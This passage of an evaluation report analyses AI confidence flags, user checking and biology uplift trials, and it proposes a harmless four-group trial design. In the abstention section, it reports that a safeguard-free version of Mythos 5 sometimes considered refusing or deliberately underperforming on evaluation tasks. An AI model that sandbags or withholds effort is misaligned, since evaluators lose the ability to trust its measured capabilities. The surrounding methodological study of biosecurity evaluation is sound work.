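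Some of the evidence suggests that models have uncertainty they don't express. Testers of Mythos 5 got inconsistent estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, so comparing sessions would have flagged some of those figures as doubtful even though the model sounded sure of them. But this comparison would miss an error that the model repeats in every session, and testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it converged on the same design regardless of prompting.

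The results for trained models also suggest that the problem is often how models express their confidence. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence, their smaller model got better at judging its answers but not at producing them. In the November 2025 comparison, a probe of the model's internal activity separated right dialogue steps from wrong ones far better than the model's stated confidence did. The probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard, so this doesn't prove that the internal activity encoded which answers were wrong. A separate scorer that read only the text did even better than the probe.

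An evaluator could test the explanations with harmless material. Suppose a baking guide gives the baking time for a sponge cake in tins of 20 and 24 centimetres. The evaluator asks the model for many baking times. Some are in the guide, and others, such as the time for a 22-centimetre tin, require interpolation. For a cake that the guide doesn't mention and the model is unlikely to have encountered, the model can only guess. Test bakes show which answers are right. For each answer, the evaluator records the model's stated confidence, whether the model labels the figure as sourced, interpolated or guessed, and how consistently it gives the same answer in fresh sessions, and a developer can add a probe.

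| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence is lower for wrong answers | The model can express its doubt when asked for a number |
| Stated confidence is uniform, but the model labels its guesses correctly | Missing expression, which a better question may fix |
| Only agreement or the probe separates right from wrong | Missing expression, which needs sampling or training to fix |
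| Nothing separates right from wrong | Missing knowledge, or methods too weak to detect it |

As a control, the evaluator should train a second probe on a different model reading the same answers. If the second probe does equally well, the signal probably comes from the text and not from the first model's internal information about its own reliability. The evaluator should also keep some kinds of question out of the original probe's training, to check that it works on unfamiliar material.

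### Letting a model decline to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research released in 2024 by the non-profit FutureHouse, lets a model reply that it has too little information. The benchmark reports accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), coverage (the share answered at all) and precision (the share of answers that are correct). If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 right, its accuracy is 48 per cent, its coverage 60 per cent and its precision 80 per cent.

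Precision alone would reward a model that answers one easy question and skips the rest. To test whether the model skips questions it would get wrong, the evaluator can afterwards require it to answer the 40 it declined. If the model gets only 12 right (30 per cent), it declined mostly where it would have been wrong. If it gets 32 right (80 per cent), it did no worse on the questions it skipped than on those it answered, so its abstentions were uninformative.

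The scoring rule affects how often a model should decline. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns nothing. Answering then pays on average only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > k / (1 + k).

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can't lower the score. A one-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence, and a four-point penalty only above 80 per cent. An evaluator who tells the model the rule and repeats the test with several penalties can see whether the model drops its least reliable answers first as the penalty rises. Repeating the test ranks the answers by confidence, whereas a single round only separates those the model gave from those it withheld.

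Anthropic's life-science tests of Mythos 5 include LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench. An accuracy score alone on either benchmark doesn't show whether the model could have recognised which of its answers were wrong. BioPRM answers "correct" by default, so that answer can mean either that the step looks sound or that the model can't tell.

In a protocol, the same idea means letting the model leave a step open and say that it doesn't know. Each open step signals low confidence, and the evaluator can later ask the model to fill it in and then check the answer. In hazardous domains, evaluators must distinguish these steps from ones the model refuses on safety grounds, because a refusal doesn't show how confident the model is. Even the version of Mythos 5 without the usual safeguards tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of tasks. Testing abstention on harmless protocols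 largely avoids this problem.

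## Estimating what confidence flags are worth to a user

A confidence flag helps only if the user checks the flagged step, finds the error and fixes it, and would not have checked that step anyway. An evaluator can estimate the benefit by adding checks to the mixed chain of 15 easy steps at 99 per cent and five hard steps at 70 per cent, which succeeds 14.5 per cent of the time without checks.

### Five checks on a 20-step chain

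Suppose a check finds and repairs five errors in six. The success rate of a hard step that goes wrong 30 per cent of the time then rises from 70 to 95 per cent, while that of an easy step rises from 99 to about 99.83 per cent.

A user who checks only the five hard steps completes the chain 66.5 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵ × 0.95⁵). Checking all 20 steps raises this to 75.5 per cent (0.9983¹⁵ × 0.95⁵), so the 15 extra checks add only nine percentage points.

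A user who picks five steps at random will check 1.25 hard steps on average. If h of the five checks fall on hard steps, end-to-end success is

0.95ʰ × 0.70⁵⁻ʰ × 0.9983⁵⁻ʰ × 0.99¹⁰⁺ʰ.

| Hard steps among the five checked | Chance of this with random checks | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.4% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 29.3% | 27.3% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 49.4% |
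| 5 | less than 0.01% | 66.5% |

Weighting each success rate by its probability gives 22.6 per cent for random checks. Checking without flags therefore adds about 8 percentage points, and knowing where to check adds another 44. An evaluator should credit the flags with only the 44 points.

Even that figure overstates the value of the flags for a user who already knows which steps are likely to go wrong. Someone who would have picked three of the five hard steps unaided starts from 36.7 per cent, so perfect flags add 30 percentage points.

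The table also shows the value of imperfect flags. If the user checks five flagged steps, the chance of success is 49.4 per cent when four of them are hard and 36.7 per cent when only three are.

### Missed steps and false alarms

Each hard step left unflagged cuts end-to-end success by about a quarter, because the step keeps its 30 per cent chance of failure. Flagging an easy step matters much less, as long as the user has checks to spare. If the flags mark all five hard steps and five easy ones, a user with ten checks can check every flagged step and will succeed 69 per cent of the time.

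The same flags are worth much less to a user who can check only five steps. If the flags aren't ranked and the user picks five of the ten flagged steps at random, the chance of success is 33 per cent, because every check used on an easy step leaves a hard one unchecked.

These figures assume that a check never does harm, but a user may "correct" a step that was right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people without specialist knowledge answer difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer. When people overrode the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model answers they rejected.

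Suppose that checking a correct step introduces an error one time in twenty. Checking the five hard steps then gives a 55 per cent chance of success, and checking five easy steps as well lowers it to 45 per cent. For an unskilled user, false alarms can reduce the chance of success even when checking uses no resources.

### Where the risk lies

Flags are most useful when a few steps account for most of the risk of failure. The table compares three 20-step chains that all succeed 14.5 per cent of the time without checks.

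| Chain | Five random checks | Five checks on the weakest steps | All 20 steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 70%, 15 at 99% | 22.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| 10 steps at 83.2%, 10 at 99% | 22.0% | 31.4% | 74.1% |
| 20 steps at 90.8% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 73.4% |

In the middle chain, even perfect flags leave half the weak steps unchecked. In the last chain, all the steps are equally weak, so it doesn't matter which five the user checks. An evaluator who knows only the end-to-end success rate can't tell these chains apart, even though flags are worth 44 points in one and nothing in another.

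That limit applies to flags that mark steps that are usually difficult. A flag could also mark an actual mistake in the current draft. The last chain averages fewer than two errors per run, so a user who could see exactly which steps had gone wrong would rarely need more than five checks and would succeed about 73 per cent of the time. An evaluator can find out which kind of flag a model gives by requesting several drafts of the same protocol and checking whether the flagged steps change when the errors occur in different steps.

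### Flags of realistic quality

Real flags fall between random and perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that most confidence measures separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would have to discard more than half of its valid ones.

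A rough calculation can estimate how much such scores would help in the mixed chain. If the confidence ratings of right and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, the five lowest-rated steps would contain half to three quarters of the wrong steps. If the user repairs five in six of those, the repair formula gives end-to-end success of about 35 to 52 per cent.

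Confidence scores for single steps may be worse than those for factual answers. The best method Liu and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.58 in its weakest result. At that level, the five lowest-rated steps would contain about a third of the errors, and the success rate would be about 26 per cent, barely better than with random checks.

*SpanUQ* (2026) gives counts of false alarms and misses. Reviewers used outside sources to check 2,000 short passages written by Qwen3-14B, a small open model. An uncertainty score based on agreement among repeated answers flagged 291 passages as doubtful, and 78 per cent of those were wrong. Of the passages it did not flag, 8.6 per cent were wrong. The score therefore caught about 60 per cent of the errors by flagging 15 per cent of the passages.

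Nearly four in five of those flags point to a real error, but about 40 per cent of the errors were in passages without a flag, where the model had made the same false claim every time. A user who judges the flags by how often they are right might find them impressive and would not discover the errors they miss.

### Finding an error and fixing it

To repair five errors in six, a user must be good at both recognising errors and correcting them. If the user recognises every error on the five hard steps but can correct only a quarter of them, the chance of success is 24 per cent even with perfect flags. That is about the same as for someone who checks steps at random but repairs five errors in six.

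*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports this problem among novices who made charts with ChatGPT. They missed some errors and design flaws, and could not always fix the ones they noticed.

To check a step, the user needs a test that shows whether it worked, a reliable reference or a willing expert. Without one of these, the user learns only that the step is doubtful. Knowing that may be a good reason to stop or choose another route, but it doesn't make the step more likely to succeed. If the user has no way to check one of the five hard steps, perfect flags give 49.4 per cent, the same as if the flags had missed that step.

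The hard steps may also be harder to check. In a small pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86 per cent of participants felt able to verify a solution to a simple problem, but only 59 per cent felt able to verify one to a complex problem. If a user could check 59 per cent of the five hard steps in the mixed chain, or about three, the chance of success would be 36.7 per cent. The true figure could be lower, since the participants were rating their own ability.

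The need for expert help also limits the estimate. Getting an answer takes time, and each request risks exposing a person with harmful intent. If each of five requests had a 10 per cent chance of ending the attempt, success with perfect flags would fall from 66.5 to 39 per cent. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but an evaluator who ignores the drawbacks of checking is assuming that this risk is zero.

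### Highlights in AI-written code

All these calculations assume that people check flagged steps. Researchers have tested this assumption on harmless tasks such as programming and shopping.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers flawed code written by an AI model and up to ten minutes per task to fix it. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on code to which the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the code that other programmers had changed most often when fixing the same program.

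| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% |
| Pieces with low probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% |
| Pieces other programmers had changed | 8.6 minutes | 50% |

The highlights based on the model's probabilities gave no benefit. Many fell on correct code, such as the name of a new variable, where the model could have chosen any of several good options. People worked about 10 per cent faster with highlights based on other programmers' changes than with those based on probabilities. The advantage of the change-based highlights over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant.

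The better highlights were close to a best case, because the researchers already knew how other people had repaired the same code. Even with these highlights, some participants said they did not know what to do, because a highlight didn't show whether to delete, add to or rewrite the code.

In one task, deleting a single highlighted character made the code pass every test but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted code with this mistake. Programmers in the other conditions made the mistake about as often, but those with the highlight submitted their code sooner. The researchers suggest that these programmers may have relied on the highlight too much, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

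### Colour-coded answers from AI search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found the clearest benefit in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. In that task, 26 per cent of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw low-confidence numbers in red and 58 per cent of those who also saw high-confidence numbers in green.

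The experiment shows that a simple flag can change what people do, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers placed the error where the tool's confidence was low. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for any later question, so a user who noticed the red number could solve the problem by asking again.

Many people still ignored the warning. In that last task, 31 people with coloured answers began by asking the tool for the whole comparison, and only 15 asked a useful follow-up question. Choosing between the two cars at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the colours raised accuracy from well below chance to slightly above it. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, 93 per cent of people with an ordinary search engine chose correctly. The two experiments used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that flags can undo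 part of the harm from a wrong answer and still leave users less accurate than people with a search engine.

### What users infer from a model's wording

If the interface shows only ordinary text, the model's confidence may not reach the user. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues compared how well three models' internal confidence and people's guesses distinguished the models' right answers from wrong ones. The internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong.

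The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", and analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging whether the model's answers were correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

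### When flags replace checking

Flags can also reduce the number of checks people make. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

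People who saw a score for each step opened a source link on 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for those who saw no scores. Shading on words raised the rate at which people agreed with the AI from 67 to 73 per cent. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66 per cent without confidence information and 62 to 65 per cent with it.

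The step scores were the model's own estimates, and the researchers deliberately did not select questions on which those estimates were good. The result is therefore weak evidence about accurate flags, but it shows that an evaluator can't assume the number of checks will stay the same when flags appear. If a user's checks on the mixed chain fell similarly, from five to three, even perfect flags would give only 36 per cent.

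How the interface presents the steps also matters. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step text was better for finding errors. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and people trusted them highly but were little inclined to verify them.

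More structure can help users find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact wrong step more often with an interactive graph than with plain text. Evaluators should therefore test the display that users would have.

### Spending a fixed number of checks

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 participants a checking budget like the one in the mixed chain. Each participant reviewed two AI-written texts and had to make exactly five checks on each. For one text, the interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. For the other, it used the same scoring model but ranked specific doubtful points and explained what might be wrong with them.

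| Result | Sentence labels | Ranked and explained points |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements on checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The ranked list clearly helped people choose which items to check, and with it nearly every check went to a real error. It helped less with judging those items, since the difference in correct judgements was not statistically significant. People with the list still misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked, even though they could open a relevant Wikipedia page.

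The number of wasted checks may not stay low in a protocol with few errors. Mei and colleagues chose texts that were neither nearly flawless nor full of mistakes, and even with the plain labels, people found a real error about two times in three. In a protocol with only one or two wrong steps, most of the five checks would have to be on correct steps.

Some participants also said that the list made them pay less attention to everything it left out. One said he would never verify a sentence that the system had not marked. If flags have that effect, an error they miss is more damaging than the calculations above suggest, because the user is less likely to notice it unaided. The study had no group without flags, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

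## Comparing groups with and without AI

If a model makes every step slightly more reliable, a comparison of groups with and without AI can make it look very helpful or almost useless, depending on the number of steps and on whether the evaluator reports the ratio of the groups' success rates or the difference between them.

### Ratios and differences

Suppose AI raises the step success rate from 90 to 93 per cent. The product rule gives these end-to-end success rates:

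| Steps | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 70% | 1.2 | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 12% | 23% | 1.9 | 11.3 points |
| 40 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 3.7 | 4.0 points |

Each extra step multiplies the ratio of the groups' success rates by 93/90, so it keeps growing. The difference between the rates peaks at about 14 percentage points, in chains of 11 or 12 steps, then shrinks because both groups nearly always fail over a long enough chain.

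An evaluator should report both the ratio and the percentage-point difference. Over 40 steps, the AI group is 3.7 times as likely to succeed, which sounds alarming but means only four more successes per hundred attempts. Reporting only the four-point difference could make the effect seem negligible, even though almost three quarters of the AI group's successes would not have happened without the model. A ratio also omits the success rate without AI. In a table of earlier studies, Gupta and colleagues list a trial whose main findings are ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 2 to 5 per cent or from 35 to 89 per cent.

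Odds ratios can add to the confusion. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates. This is the case in the 40-step chain, where the odds ratio is 3.9. Over five steps, the odds ratio is 1.6, although the success rate rises by a factor of only 1.2. If the evaluator publishes each group's success rate, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Long chains are also hard to study because so few people finish them. A trial of the 40-step chain with about 76 people in each group would average one success without AI and four with it. A standard one-sided test would find a significant difference only about one time in five, even though the model nearly quadruples the success rate.

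### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far had this problem. Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model a virology workflow, using low-risk materials. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no training in the laboratory work. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

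The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) succeeded, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

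The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the group without AI, and a rough calculation gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain of, say, 15 points for novices using the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a doubling from a low base.

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the result from 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The forecasters were also too optimistic, with median forecasts of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

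Because so few people finished, the trial had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, or a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Even for a tripling of the odds, the chance was only 73 per cent.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. The model estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85 per cent that the effect is positive. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is less reliable than one planned in advance. The estimate also applies only to a single task. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the model's direct estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which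 is much lower than the 2.9 obtained by cubing 1.42.

Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks also gives the wrong completion rate. Active Site explains the low completion rate by the fact that the chance of passing all three core tasks is a product of the chances for each. Multiplying the published rates gives about 2 per cent for the AI group and 1.2 per cent for the internet group. Both figures are far below the observed completion rates, which were higher for the internet group. The likely cause is the selection effect described earlier, since people who passed one task were probably more likely to pass the others.

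Even the 5.2 and 6.6 per cent are not success rates for a complete chain, because the researchers deliberately kept the tasks separate. Participants did not carry the product of one task into the next, so an undetected error in one could not ruin another. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Adding those stages would lower both groups' success rates, but nobody knows by how much, or whether AI would help with them.

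### Partial uplift, or gains that never reach the end

The AI group did better at completing parts of the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one of one task. (Active Site's shorter summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps.) In a separate analysis of how far people got in each task, the estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81 to 96 per cent across tasks.

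The AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent tests. Each figure is the share of the original group that got at least that far, so a group that takes an early lead tends to stay ahead at later steps. More people in the AI group started the tasks, and that alone could account for much of the lead, even if the models were no help afterwards.

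One reading of the results is that AI gave partial uplift that also raised completion, but by too little for the trial to detect. The other is that AI got more people through the early steps, but the additional people then failed at later ones. Suppose that without AI, 40 people in a group of 100 get past the early steps, and six of those finish. With AI, 60 get past them. If the extra 20 are as capable as the other 40, about nine people finish, and a trial of this size would be unlikely to distinguish nine from six. If the extra 20 all lack a skill that the later steps require, six people finish, and even a larger trial would find no gain in completion.

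*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalysed AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks to help explain where people failed. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group passed an early stage, but only 12 went on to complete the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had made choices in their last attempt that could have led to success. The others' last attempts would have failed however well they did the physical work.

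The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 per cent that the original records imply. It may be lower for novices in general, because the 29 who made workable choices could also have been better in the laboratory. Many of the other participants had made what this report calls a silent critical error, often after bad advice from a model, and the score sheet had recorded a pass.

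This weakens the evidence of progress at that stage, since some people who seemed to have passed it had not. An evaluator would have to recode the internet group's records in the same way to know how this affects the comparison between groups. The result also weakens the argument that novices will always fail at the hands-on work, whatever advice they get. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle poorly written questions better. If so, some of the early gains that did not lead to completed tasks in 2025 might now do so, although only a new laboratory trial could confirm it.

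In an essay published by METR, one of the trial's authors points out that the results of such trials depend on both what a model can do and how well participants use it. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. A determined user with more practice might gain more. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to pass the cell culture task. Perhaps heavier use doesn't help, or perhaps people who were struggling asked more questions.

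The most likely explanation is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help with parts of the work. The trial can't show whether that help would have raised completion, and its result is a poor guide to models that give better advice.

### Eighteen ways for a protocol to fail

Anthropic's trial of written protocols involved no hands-on work, but it also had no complete successes. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours of working time to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Graders scored each protocol against a 96-point rubric and checked it for 18 critical failures.

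| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more people had only the internet, and the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than they did. Before the trial results, Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures, or 10 per cent of the 18. No group came close, and even the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures.

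A pass-or-fail comparison would show zero complete protocols with either the older or the newer model, which could hide a difference between them. If all 18 points are equally difficult and a mistake at one doesn't affect the others, an average of 6.6 failures means that each point goes wrong 37 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting all 18 right is (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸.

| Average critical failures | Implied chance of a complete protocol |
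|---|---|
| 6.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (benchmark for a notable result) | 15% |

On these assumptions, the newer model makes a complete protocol about 27 times as likely, but a group of 12 using it would still have a 91 per cent chance of producing none. An evaluator would need about 400 participants for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Zero successes among 12 people is also weak evidence that success is rare, since it is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 22 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent implied by Anthropic's benchmark.

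These percentages show how much two zero results can hide, but they are not estimates of real success rates, because they rest on unsafe assumptions. Some points are probably much harder than others. If everyone failed at the same four of the 18 points and rarely failed at the other 14, the average could still be 4.3, but nobody would ever write a complete protocol. The results offer slight evidence of this. If the points were equally hard and independent, about four of the 12 people with Mythos Preview should have had fewer than four critical failures, but at most two did.

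Differences between participants would have the opposite effect. If half the participants averaged one critical failure and the other half averaged 7.6, the group average would still be 4.3, but 36 per cent of the first half, or 18 per cent of the whole group, would write a complete protocol. The same average is therefore compatible with success rates of zero, 0.7 and 18 per cent. Anthropic could narrow this range without revealing anything hazardous by publishing how many participants had each number of failures and how often participants failed at the same points.

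Differences between trials also matter. In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people with its successor, Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With about ten people in each group, the difference could also be chance. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 is larger, and those two groups worked under the same conditions, but they were still small.

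The drop in critical failures could matter for a user who can get a draft corrected, even without a complete protocol. Five well-placed checks might fix a protocol with four wrong steps but not one with seven. Anthropic stresses that there is still a large gap between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

### Novices answering biology questions

Studies that use written questions find much larger effects than laboratory trials do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten of them had no science background and answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and usually did one longer task each, either with or without AI. Participants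 using AI could choose among several leading models of 2025.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to over 17 per cent with it, so the ratio of the success rates is nearer 3.5 and the difference is about 12 percentage points. This is still a large effect. Novices with AI also did better than experts, who had the internet but no AI, on three of the four sets with expert scores.

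The gain did not extend to the multi-step virology task, which was the one most like a long protocol. People scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, which is not a significant difference. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which may have left the AI with little to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Neither this result nor the 4.16 figure therefore establishes whether AI would help someone complete a long task.

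Novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, they scored 0.42, while the best model scored 0.61. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview alone also averaged slightly fewer critical failures than the biologists who used it. Users may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, although 83 per cent of the novices with AI made some attempt to verify what the models told them.

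Deferring also means accepting the model's mistakes, unless something like a reliable confidence flag shows the user when to check.

Participants also reported how confident they were in their answers. People with AI were more confident than people without it at every stage, and both groups were overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100 per cent sure, they averaged about 45 per cent accuracy, compared with about 35 per cent for people without AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI users were better calibrated, especially at moderate to high confidence.

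The AI users' better calibration doesn't mean that they were better at recognising their own mistakes, because overconfident people become better calibrated simply by getting more answers right. The results concern participants' confidence in finished answers. Participants did not see the models' confidence in each step, so the study can't show whether that information would have helped.

### Trials since mid-2026

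Newer trials have not filled this gap. The trial by Gupta and colleagues, from July 2026, is by far the largest, with 527 teams writing plans and 67 experts grading them without knowing which tools each team had used. It was large enough to detect much smaller effects than those above, but the experts graded plans rather than completed work, and none of the three conditions tested confidence flags.

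*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial at the other extreme, in which ten novices planned a hypothetical biological task with Beam, a new model, and ten others used Kimi K3. Graders scored the plans on 14 weighted pass-or-fail points. Because there were so few people and one extreme result, the developers conclude only that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but measuring the uplift from either requires an internet-only group, which this trial lacked.

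The September 2026 exercise, in which biologists used Claude Mythos 5.1 to plan how to protect a crop, also had no group without AI. Anthropic reports that seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

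None of these studies compares people who use the same model with and without flags on its doubtful steps. A comparison between AI and the internet measures only the net effect of the model's good advice and the errors people don't notice. If the AI group does no better, the model may have given little useful advice, or its errors may have cancelled out the benefit. Flags would make little difference in the first case but might make a large one in the second.

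### A trial with and without flags

A trial on harmless work could separate these effects by using four groups:

1. Internet only.
2. Internet and an AI model.
3. Internet and the same model, with flags on its least confident steps.
4. Internet and the same model, with the same number of flags on randomly chosen steps.

The task could be to measure how much food colouring a soft drink contains. Participants would prepare samples of known strength, measure how much light each one absorbs, and use those readings to calculate the amount of colouring in the drink. A participant succeeds if the answer is within 10 per cent of the laboratory's measurement. The work is safe, takes a day and allows silent errors. For example, someone who dilutes the drink by the wrong amount still gets a plausible number.

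Today's leading models might write such a familiar protocol almost perfectly, leaving almost no errors to flag. The evaluator should therefore test the task beforehand and add unfamiliar equipment or awkward restrictions until each draft contains one or two natural errors. Planted errors would be unsuitable because the model's confidence in a step it wrote can't indicate whether someone else later inserted a mistake.

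The evaluator would have the model write a set of 20-step drafts and rate its confidence in each step. Each draft would go to three people, one in each AI group, so that no group gets better drafts by luck. Participants could question the model freely. In the third group, software would flag the five steps with the lowest confidence, and in the fourth it would flag five at random. The flags should look the same in both groups. To avoid deceiving anyone, the evaluator could tell both groups in advance that some participants will see informative flags and others won't.

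Everyone, including the internet-only group, would have up to five checks. For each check, the participant would show one step to a technician, who would say whether it works and correct it if it doesn't. Technicians should follow a script and not know which group the participant is in, so they should see the step without its flag. Participants could check unflagged steps or leave checks unused, since flags may change how much people check. In a later trial, the technician could identify errors without correcting them, to test whether people can use a flag when no expert will fix the problem.

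The success rates below are invented to show how to read the results:

| Group | Success |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% |
| AI | 20% |
| AI with random flags | 17% |
| AI with confidence flags | 40% |

An ordinary trial would compare only the top two rows and report that AI raises success by 15 percentage points, to four times the baseline. With confidence flags, success rises by 35 points, to eight times the baseline. Success is 23 points higher with confidence flags than with random ones, and this difference is the value of the information in the model's confidence. Random flags lower success by three points compared with no flags, perhaps because people check the flagged steps instead of the ones they would have chosen themselves. Without the random group, an evaluator couldn't tell whether confidence flags work because they mark the right steps or because any flag makes people more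 careful.

Participants in the second group might create their own flags by asking the model which steps it has low confidence in. The evaluator shouldn't forbid this, because real users can do it too, but should record how often it happens. If it is common, the gap between the second and third groups will understate how much confidence information helps.

The number of participants needed depends on how good the flags are. In the mixed chain of the previous section, five random checks gave a success rate of about 23 per cent, and flags of realistic quality gave between 35 and 52 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the two flagged groups, the trial would need about 40 people per group if confidence flags give 52 per cent success, but about 205 if they give 35 per cent. Four groups of 205 make 820 people, more than five times as many as in the Active Site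 trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, but it lasted eight weeks, and a one-day task should cost far less per person.

A smaller trial could still measure whether people check the steps that are wrong. Five random checks on a 20-step protocol cover a quarter of the wrong steps on average. If confidence flags raised that share to half, about 55 wrong steps per group, or roughly 35 drafts, would be enough to detect the change. The evaluator would need somewhat more because errors in the same draft are not independent. This measure is more sensitive than completion but can't replace it, since people may check a step that is wrong and still fail at the bench.

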